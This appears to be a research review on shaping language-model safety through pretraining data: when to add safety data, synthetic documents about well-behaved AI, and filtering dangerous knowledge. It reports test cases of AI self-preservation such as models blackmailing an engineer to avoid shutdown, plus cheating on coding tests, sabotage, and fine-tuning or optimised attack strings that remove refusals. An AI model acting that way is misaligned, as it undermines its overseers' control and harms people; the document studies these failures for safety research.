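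Most evidence from models above 3 billion parameters concerns later training. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in different orders. With problems sorted by the number of reasoning steps, Gemma3-4B scored 25.8 per cent on the MATH test when trained on easy problems first and 19.5 per cent when trained on hard ones first. On the easier GSM8K test, Mistral-7B scored 59.8 per cent with easy problems first and 65.6 per cent with hard ones first. The models came from different families, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. Each test used only 512 problems, so gaps of two or three points could well be due to chance.

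The widest gap in model size is in Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Adding the GSM8K and MATH training problems at the end of pretraining improved the 8-billion-parameter model's validation results by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH, but the gains at 405 billion parameters were negligible. Meta attributes this to the larger model already reasoning well enough without such examples.

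Bergsma and colleagues offer another explanation. The final stage of the 405-billion-parameter model covered only 40 million tokens, or about three steps at 16 million tokens per step. The learning rate was already close to zero, so the problems could hardly have changed the model, however useful they were. The result is therefore only weak evidence that late data matters less in large models.

There is little evidence on how the effects of training order change with scale. Elgaar and Amiri tested models of up to 1 billion parameters and Zhang and colleagues up to 3 billion, and neither team kept the number of tokens per parameter constant. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of several pretraining orders above 10 billion parameters.

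### When to introduce safety data

Safety researchers first changed pretraining, rather than only later stages, in models even smaller than these. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into the pretraining of models with about 100 million parameters. These models produced less toxic text than ones that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning. In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed a broader set of methods, called safety pretraining, and used them from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods but started them at different points in pretraining.

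There are three main interventions. The first, contextualised rewriting, uses another language model to rewrite harmful web pages, keeping the useful facts and explaining why the behaviour they describe is dangerous. The second turns the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, explains why and sometimes suggests a safer alternative. The third inserts a special tag at random points in harmful text, with a 5 per cent chance at each token. The model being trained learns to predict the tag in such text, so the probability it gives to the tag works as a warning signal.

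A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this signal. It develops ten continuations of an answer at once and discards the half most likely to produce the tag next. Ordinary decoding in these experiments chose each token from the ten most probable and did not use the signal.

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text, using about 6 × 10²¹ operations per run. In three models, the interventions began after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training. Until then the models saw only safe text, so a late start did not expose them to untreated harmful text. A fourth model, labelled 100 per cent, trained on safe text throughout, as if its developers had filtered out everything harmful.

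The main measure was attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out. These were the safest starting points:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack text | little difference | 20% or 60% |

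The further fine-tuning used harmless problems, but such training can still weaken a model's refusals. In the last test, an algorithm searched for a string of text that would make each model comply. A developer who plans to use SafeBeam would thus mostly want to introduce safety data at once, while one who uses ordinary decoding might do better to wait.

Under ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Training only on safe text therefore does not guarantee safe behavior. The result also fits other evidence that some toxic data can make later safety training easier.

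Starting the intervention early did not obviously reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2 per cent when it started at 0 per cent of training, 36.7 at 20, 35.6 at 60 and 36.1 with safe text only. On trivia questions, the model with the earliest start scored 12.7 per cent and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0. Sam and colleagues credit the quality of the synthetic text. With ordinary decoding, early interventions also slightly improved compliance with harmless requests.

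Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge before it learns about safety, because early interventions could teach only shallow rules. But SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which more training should strengthen. Their measurements of the models' internal activations support the second idea, because harmful and safe text were easiest to tell apart when tagging began at the start of training. They have no similar test of the first idea.

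### What a result at one size allows

A later start also meant less safety data, so timing and quantity changed together. If treated text made up the same share of the mixture once introduced, a start at 60 per cent would give the model only two-fifths as much of it as a start at 0 per cent. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, but this doesn't rule out quantity as the whole explanation, because its effect could rise and then fall. A better test would keep the number of safety tokens fixed and change only their position, as the mathematics experiments did.

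The difference between starting at 0 and at 20 per cent could also be due to chance. The reported spread in attack success reflects repeated sampling of answers, not repeated pretraining, so the difference might not appear with new seeds. Each run took about 5,000 H100-hours, so two more runs for each of the four starting points would take about 40,000. That is little compute for a safety decision about a frontier model, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is more than 6,000 times as large.

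Even if the result is exactly right at 1.7 billion parameters, it isn't clear what copying it to a larger model would mean. A start at 20 per cent is a fifth of the run, but it is also 120 billion tokens, or about 71 tokens per parameter. For a model with 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, these give very different instructions:

| What the developer keeps the same | When safety data starts in the large run |
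|---|---|
| Share of the run | after 3.6 trillion tokens (20%) |
| Number of tokens | after 120 billion tokens (0.7%) |
| Tokens per parameter | after 64 trillion tokens, so never |

Sam and colleagues' explanation suggests another rule, which is to start once the model has learned enough about language and the world. Larger models usually reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so for them this might mean starting much earlier than 20 per cent. The learning-rate schedule could also change the best starting point, and Sam and colleagues tested only one schedule. Their latest start left 240 billion tokens of training, so the results don't cover alignment documents that developers add only near the end.

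The experiment gives teams good reason to test timing rather than assume the earliest start is always safest. It doesn't justify starting at 20 per cent in a frontier model, or predicting whether the benefit of waiting would persist, fade or reverse. A developer who can't run a larger test has some reason to include safety data from the beginning, which worked best with SafeBeam in most tests and didn't reduce ability. At 1.7 billion parameters, however, it wasn't the safest option under ordinary decoding. Repeating the experiment at two or three model sizes, with a fixed share of safety data and several seeds, would at least show whether the best starting point changes with size.

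## Adding documents about how AI systems behave

Sam and colleagues' safety data mostly taught models how to handle harmful requests, but other safety data describes how AI systems behave. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. A model learns to predict this text, and when developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant, it may act the way the text suggests an AI would. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. The proposed remedy is a form of synthetic document training, in which a language model writes articles, reports and stories about AI systems that behave well, and developers train a new model on them as if they were ordinary web text.

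This is the best public example of a safety finding about pretraining data that a second team retested on a much stronger model. It tests premise 4, that the measure reflects what the team wants, and premise 5, that the effect persists through later training.

### The original experiment

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In each of their test's 4,174 questions, an AI system must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help it gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. In one question, a model designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

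Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. For each question in the first group, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar choice and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents include news stories, research papers and film plots, and explain why the system rejected the other option. The textbook questions have no matching documents, so the answers to them show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the training text.

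One model trained on the ordinary corpus, and another trained on what remained after filtering by a list of AI-related terms removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. Two more trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 5.5 billion tokens of examples, roughly 1 per cent of the total, with good examples for one model and bad examples for the other. On the article questions, the good examples lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and filtering lowered it to 31. On the textbook questions, the good examples lowered it from 40 to 6 per cent, and filtering to 22. The bad examples made the model slightly worse on the article questions but had no effect on the textbook ones.

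Each model was trained only once, which took about 20,000 H100-hours and cost about $35,000, so the error bars reflect only changes to the prompt. The 36-point fall is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The measure is a more serious concern, because picking one of two stated options is much easier than behaving well through a long task with tools, which models of this size can't manage.

Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice still made all the models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on good examples. That model also had a lower average score on seven capability tests, at 45 per cent compared with 49 per cent for the baseline.

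### What post-training changed

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried adding the documents late, using only 500 million tokens of them. These went either into midtraining, the last 9 per cent of base training, or into an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens, where ordinary text made up the other half. These are the rates of misaligned choices:

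| Documents added | Article questions, before → after post-training | Textbook questions, before → after post-training |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 44.7% → 34.9% | 39.6% → 29.2% |
| None, AI-related text removed | 30.9% → 30.8% | 21.7% → 24.6% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% → 13.2% | 5.9% → 9.6% |
| Good examples in midtraining | 6.0% → 24.2% | 4.3% → 21.6% |
| Good examples in the final stage | 0.9% → 15.2% | 0.6% → 12.6% |
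| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% → 26.9% | 40.1% → 19.0% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67.2% → 44.6% | 59.8% → 37.9% |
| Bad examples in the final stage | 73.5% → 45.7% | 67.9% → 39.0% |

Post-training shrank the benefit of good examples from 36 to 22 points on the article questions. Before post-training, adding good examples in midtraining worked 3 points better than adding them throughout training, with a small fraction of the documents. After post-training, it worked 11 points worse, so a team that tested only base models could easily have chosen the weaker option.

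Adding examples of bad behaviour throughout training caused the sign change described earlier. On the textbook questions, the model went from matching the baseline to beating it by 10 points. Models that saw these examples late in training stayed worse than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

The same model's rate of misaligned choices also fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad examples in its text had not changed. The team found no obvious error in the set-up, and the drop remains unexplained. Without a second seed, it is hard to know whether the documents caused this model's later advantage. We can be considerably more confident in the 22-point benefit of good examples.

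Ordinary training can also produce a low rate of misaligned choices on this test. OLMo 3 7B, a public model, made misaligned choices on 15.2 per cent of the article questions without any of these documents. Tice and colleagues used a simplified version of its post-training recipe. Their model trained with good examples throughout scored 13.2 per cent, and their best model, which combined filtering with good examples in the final stage, scored 11.9 per cent. OLMo 3 trained on more text and also went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the documents might add much less to a stronger training pipeline.

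### OpenAI's retrial

OpenAI tested this again on a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training. The researchers left out safety training so that it would neither hide nor amplify the effect of the documents.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three copies also chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had, which left less room for improvement.

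The order did not hold in seven tests of chat behaviour, which included deception in conversations resampled from real ChatGPT use. On five of them, good and bad examples led to similar scores. The copy with good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the untreated copy on all seven. If models just imitated the AI systems in their training documents, the bad examples should have lowered scores. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaves.

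The last group of tests ran the models as agents. Some gave them chances to break rules secretly, and others set coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The copy with good examples did best on two of these tests and worst on another. The three copies' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

A lot had changed besides the size of the model:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
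|---|---|---|
| Amount of documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when added late | about 340 million tokens |
| Stage | throughout base training, in midtraining or just after it | between pretraining and reasoning training |
| Other text in that stage | about 99%, or half in the final stage | none |
| Post-training | conversations and preference pairs, with some safety data | reasoning, mathematics and coding, without safety data |
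| Tests | two-option questions | the same questions, plus chat and agent tests |
| Reasoning before answering | no | yes |

Even the dose alone is hard to compare with the late doses, because it had a similar number of tokens but made up all of the text in its stage.

The multiple-choice questions are the only outcome measured in both experiments, and the effect on them went in the same direction in both. A reversal on the agent tests would require a benefit in the small model and harm in the large one. But the small model was too weak to take those tests, and the large model showed no clear harm. The result is a failure to generalise from answering questions to acting, which counts against premise 4. The smaller differences after reasoning training also raise doubts about premise 5.

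Tice was more optimistic, replying that the effect on similar questions had survived heavy reinforcement learning, that the models lost no general ability, and that some agent tests close to the subject of the documents did show gains. The team had also made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better documents might work better. Tice accepted that the results did not extend to scheming tests in general, and that bad examples mostly helped as much as good ones.

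The point about the dataset is good, since nobody had designed those documents to improve a frontier model. The gains on individual agent tests are weaker evidence because, with several tests and three models, each model will probably come first on something. The copy with good examples also came last on one test.

### Documents that explain why

Anthropic got better results with different documents. In a fictional test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which then consisted mostly of chat without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on its pretraining and acted as an AI would in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in one such scenario had a name other than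 Claude.

The team trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AI characters. The stories did not target blackmail. Many showed an ordinary difficult conversation and described the AI's reasons and state of mind. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

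The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues gave this training to four versions of a smaller Claude model, and the three that had been trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because harmlessness training encourages the same behavior as the documents, while training on mathematics and code rewards only correct answers. The result therefore supports premise 5 less strongly than it would if the advantage had lasted through a full run of capability training.

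Training on conversations also worked. Kutasov and colleagues used 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The average rate of bad behaviour across three tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22 to about 1 per cent. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it also made other changes to safety training. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

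*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers a clearer account of why such documents might help. Examples of good behaviour often fit several motives. An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie might value low prices or favour American products. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on documents giving one of these reasons, then fine-tuned both on identical cheese preferences. The copy trained on the low-price documents went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

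They used the same approach to discourage models from protecting themselves at others' expense. The documents explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement, and the fine-tuning examples were simple conversations. The test made the model an email agent that discovers it may be replaced:

| Model | Untreated | Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
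| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is the fairer baseline for judging what the documents added. These averages cover four training seeds, which makes them more reliable than most results in this area. But with enough fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both versions approached zero. Li and colleagues warn that the method might add little to heavy reasoning post-training, which fits what happened at OpenAI.

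In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits, then added chat examples that showed those traits. The chat examples helped on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gain from the chat examples.

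It took weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and they often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model and to plan how each document would show a trait and why that trait mattered. The team also removed stock plots, such as a character who objects to Gemini's behaviour and then realises that Gemini was right. It did not test most of these changes separately.

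This history makes OpenAI's negative result less conclusive, since a first attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to scale. It also calls for some caution about the successes, because a team that keeps revising its documents until the tests improve may partly be selecting documents that scored well by chance.

### The same documents in models of different sizes

None of these experiments isolates model size. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using similar training for models with 4 to 110 billion parameters. The models had to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly, while control models trained on ordinary text. All of them then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. The test used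 cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest.

With 50 million tokens of charter documents, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 12 per cent of test cases, compared with 9 per cent for its control. The 12-billion-parameter model followed it in 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for its control. The smaller model could apply the charter, because it did so about 95 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on assignments that clearly favoured the charter. But it didn't use the documents to interpret ambiguous examples. A team with only a 4-billion-parameter proxy would have wrongly concluded that the documents don't work.

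The effect remained fragile in larger models. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. This cut the share of charter choices from 90 to 13 per cent in the 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. The models with 12 and 27 billion parameters showed the same weakness. The largest model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a questionnaire would have missed the change.

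Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter documents. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the documents increased how often the model followed the charter by 34 percentage points when it learned the task from examples, but by only 8 when it learned through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often cited the charter's rules and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

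Most of these results come from one training run each, and following a fictional charter is very different from refusing to deceive people. Still, they suggest how different companies' findings could be consistent. Documents can influence which motive a model learns from later training that fits several motives, but even a small amount of later training that favours a different motive can override that influence.

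The benefit of Minder and colleagues' reflections on values also grew with scale. In their 3-billion-parameter model, reflections added only during midtraining did not improve choices on the moral dilemmas, whereas Tice and colleagues succeeded with documents added late. The midtraining reflections did help the model resist attempts to get around its safeguards. The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that used the same persona as the reflections.

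They conclude that small experiments may underestimate the effect of this sort of intervention. The results at 4 and 12 billion parameters support that, but only for a modest range of sizes.

Fiction may be another example. When Tice and colleagues replaced documents about specific dilemmas with stories, the results were much worse, and they wondered whether their 6.9-billion-parameter model was too small to learn from stories. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories worked well in Claude models. But one of Tice and colleagues' story sets only added a kind AI companion to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, while Anthropic's stories explained how an AI character made its decisions. How the stories are written may therefore matter as much as the size of the model.

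### Whether stronger models would distrust the documents

A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that the benefit might reverse in more capable models. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text and why, so a strong enough model could recognise the documents as fabrications. It would also have learned from the rest of its training data that people worry about controlling AI. The post suggests that the personality that best fits both facts might be that of a child who discovers that its parents raised it on a false picture of the world. Such a model could distrust its developers and hide its intentions from them.

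The post calls this speculative, and the replies raised several objections. One was that a model with a good starting character seems less likely to resent its training than one without. Another was that the model would need to understand its situation while reading the documents, or remember them in detail later. Developers also use synthetic text for many other purposes, so it isn't obvious why a model would resent these documents in particular.

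The relevant evidence is limited. Earlier work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested that models learn less from sources that look unreliable. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues found that a source's apparent reliability made little difference to whether synthetic documents changed a model's beliefs. The post's author replied that the same study found implanted beliefs brittle when they contradicted basic facts about the world. A larger model, with a more consistent picture of the world, might treat more of the documents as contradicting basic facts. The 2025 study also used only about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion.

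The argument predicts a crossover at some model size larger than those tested so far. Nobody has observed one, and none of the experiments described here tested for this kind of distrust. The benefits reported in Claude and Gemini models are slight evidence against an early crossover, but a model that hid its distrust could also do well on those tests.

Both sides of the discussion support telling the model openly that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. This would remove the deception that the argument depends on, though it is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's efforts to make its documents more realistic. A team could train copies of a model on labelled and unlabelled versions of the same documents and compare them at several sizes. If the labels did no harm, there would be little reason to leave them out. But finding that labels made no difference in small models would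 do little to settle the worry about distrust, because a model that can't recognise its own situation has no grounds for distrust.

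## Removing dangerous knowledge and tolerating harmful documents

A safety filter discards pages because they contain dangerous information, such as papers that could help someone make a biological weapon, whereas an ordinary quality filter discards pages that seem worthless. Nobody can trick a model into revealing material it never learned. Safety filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can fine-tune away the model's refusals and no company screens their requests.

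### Filters for weapons-related text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for text related to biological threats. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that overlaps with what an attacker would need to know. The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

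The filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which was about 8 per cent of pretraining documents. The stronger version removes everything flagged. The weaker version does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it uses a small classifier to keep flagged documents that look harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary, the weaker filter brought WMDP-Bio scores close to chance without a notable loss of other knowledge, while the stronger one slightly lowered scores on the MMLU exam questions.

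The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of papers from the collection that the test questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. In this experiment, they failed even when the models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all. O'Brien and colleagues had less success with synthetic document training, which they report as a negative result at this scale.

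A filter at Anthropic had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" model, whose parameter count is not public. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, measured from the guessing level:

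$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = 0.33$$

Raw accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so filtering had little measurable knowledge to remove.

A classifier's accuracy on test examples may also be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. The team compared classifiers on model-written examples of harmful and harmless documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second step after a cheaper classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written examples.

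Both experiments used one model size, so neither shows how a filter's effect changes with scale.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters at the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. Models this small have too little dangerous knowledge to measure, so the researchers instead tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

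A document filter keeps or discards whole documents. An article about indoor farming may contain one sentence about salmonella, and the filter must either keep that sentence or discard the rest of the article with it. Rathi and Radford's classifier instead labels every token. In the more effective version of their method, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model does not learn to predict the placeholder. In models with 521 million parameters, this raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, with less damage to performance on biology.

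They express the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute C reaches a loss L on medical text,

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs to reach } L}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token filtering. At the compute-optimal ratio, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so dividing 1.8 billion by the square root of each slowdown gives the size of the equivalent unfiltered model. The document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters would, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million.

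The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve beyond the data, since 22 million is well below the size of the smallest model in the experiment. Compute ratios also make differences in loss look very large. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would raise loss by 19 per cent and a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise it by 56 per cent. On two medical exams, both filtered models scored near chance.

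The 7,000-fold figure describes what the model failed to learn from text without medicine, not how much compute an attacker needs to restore the knowledge. An attacker who has medical text can train the model on it directly, and the compute required has to be measured separately.

The trend is more informative than the exact figure. Both kinds of filtering had larger effects in larger models, so a team that tested only a 61-million-parameter model would have underestimated those effects.

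### A larger effect in a more capable model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) show the same trend continuing to 5 billion parameters. They compared ordinary models of seven sizes, from 50 million parameters up, with models trained without text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the ordinary models on the missing subjects but stayed close on general text and on virology, which their training data included.

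Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so its further progress depends more on text about the subject itself. This is a plausible reason why a small proxy would underestimate a filter's effect. The trend is less certain at the largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters, because they trained only one model of each kind at those sizes.

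However, these results are all relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss on the dangerous subject, unfiltered | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Loss on the dangerous subject, filtered | 3.10 | 2.60 |
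| Effect of the filter | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Suppose a model becomes useful to an attacker once its loss falls below 2.70. The filter's effect is four times as large in the large model, but only the small model is safe after filtering. Premise 3 holds, since the filter helps at both sizes. But a developer who needs to keep a model below a fixed level of danger has to predict how capable it will still be after filtering, as well as the filter's effect.

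A far larger model showed a similar result. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did this by removing cybersecurity data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures, as reported in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). It still outperformed Moonshot's previous model.

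This is the only published comparison found near frontier scale. It shows a benefit, as expected, but it can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of reinforcement learning. The remaining ability is also high. Other developers filter too. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its open-weight model reused the weapons-related pretraining filters from GPT-4o. But without figures for an unfiltered copy, such statements can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

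### Resistance to retraining

Whether filtered models also become harder to retrain as they grow depends on how researchers define the attack. Roland and colleagues gave the attacker about 0.5 million tokens at every model size, and larger filtered models recovered less of the gap. But the models' training data grew a hundredfold, so the attack became much smaller relative to pretraining. The researchers say this trend is partly to be expected.

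Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead measured how much text an attacker needs to undo filtering in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss on such papers matched an unfiltered model's. This took 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model and 0.10 million for the largest, so document filtering did not make larger models more resistant to this attack.

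Those 0.1 million tokens are about a three-thousandth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. The studies used different measures, which probably explains most of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss, and their unfiltered models had trained on educational web pages. A few medical papers could therefore lower a filtered model's loss quickly by teaching it a format and style that the unfiltered model also lacked, but 0.1 million tokens can't contain much medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which depend more on facts. A team that used only the loss could conclude that filtering is nearly worthless, even though exam questions suggest that it is fairly durable.

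Glarou and Jaggi's main proposal is to filter out the medical documents and then use some of them to train the model to predict that text worse. They do this for one step after every 50 ordinary training steps. An attacker then needed 3 times as much text as with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, 4 times at 224 million, 14 times at 521 million and 20 times at 1.03 billion, where they set the suppression to be weaker. An experiment on small models alone would therefore have underestimated how much the method helps in larger ones.

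They also tested when to begin suppression, which bears on the question that Sam and colleagues left open by testing only one model size. For a fixed number of suppression steps, starting after 60 per cent of pretraining gave the most resistance. But at 521 million parameters, starting immediately kept about 85 per cent of that resistance and did less harm to general knowledge and biology. Starting early compared less well in smaller models. This supports the idea that suppression can begin earlier in training for larger models, though the models tested spanned only a fivefold range of sizes.

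### Why Anthropic judged filtering insufficient

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided not to rely on filtering training data to prevent chemical and biological misuse. Removing only text directly about weapons had a relatively small effect on the model's abilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expected that a strong effect would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering out data that teaches models to do such research, but this did not provide enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

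Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the account left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. He asked how much harmless knowledge the model lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, and whether the filter was a simple word list or something more sophisticated. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, which had prevented most of the collateral damage in his own project. His other questions were whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

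These are fair questions, and without answers Wei's account can't establish that the effect of filtering fades with scale. But it fits the published evidence reasonably well. Chen and colleagues' filter was fairly narrow and had a small effect, while O'Brien and colleagues' much broader one removed about a twelfth of all documents. The two companies' situations also differ, because Anthropic can screen every request to its models and so compares filtering with a strong alternative. The developer of an open-weight model can't screen requests, so a partial safeguard may be the best one available.

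Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the filtered model lacks the knowledge, that it can't infer the knowledge, and that it can't use the knowledge when it gets it from another source.

The near-chance scores at 6.9 billion parameters are good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, at least for the facts on the test. It is harder to show that a model lacks knowledge of a whole subject, because models can learn from small amounts of relevant text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in filtered models of DNA and proteins, which don't train on ordinary text, and that common techniques can recover it.

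Filtering assumes that the model can't work out the missing facts. A capable model might reconstruct them from general science, and the better it reasons, the less a filter would achieve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Roland and colleagues' results are mild evidence against such reconstruction up to 5 billion parameters, since the larger models did not make up for the missing text. But they measured next-token prediction, and models of that size are poor at long chains of reasoning. If the ability emerges only at some larger size, experiments on smaller models won't detect it. A better test would be to ask filtered and unfiltered models questions whose answers follow from facts that both have learned, and check whether the gap between their scores closes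 as the models grow.

Models trained without dangerous documents can still use the information in them when it is supplied in the prompt. EleutherAI's researchers wrote questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered model scored close to guessing without the abstract, but nearly as high as the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, was much better at preventing this, but fine-tuning could undo it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

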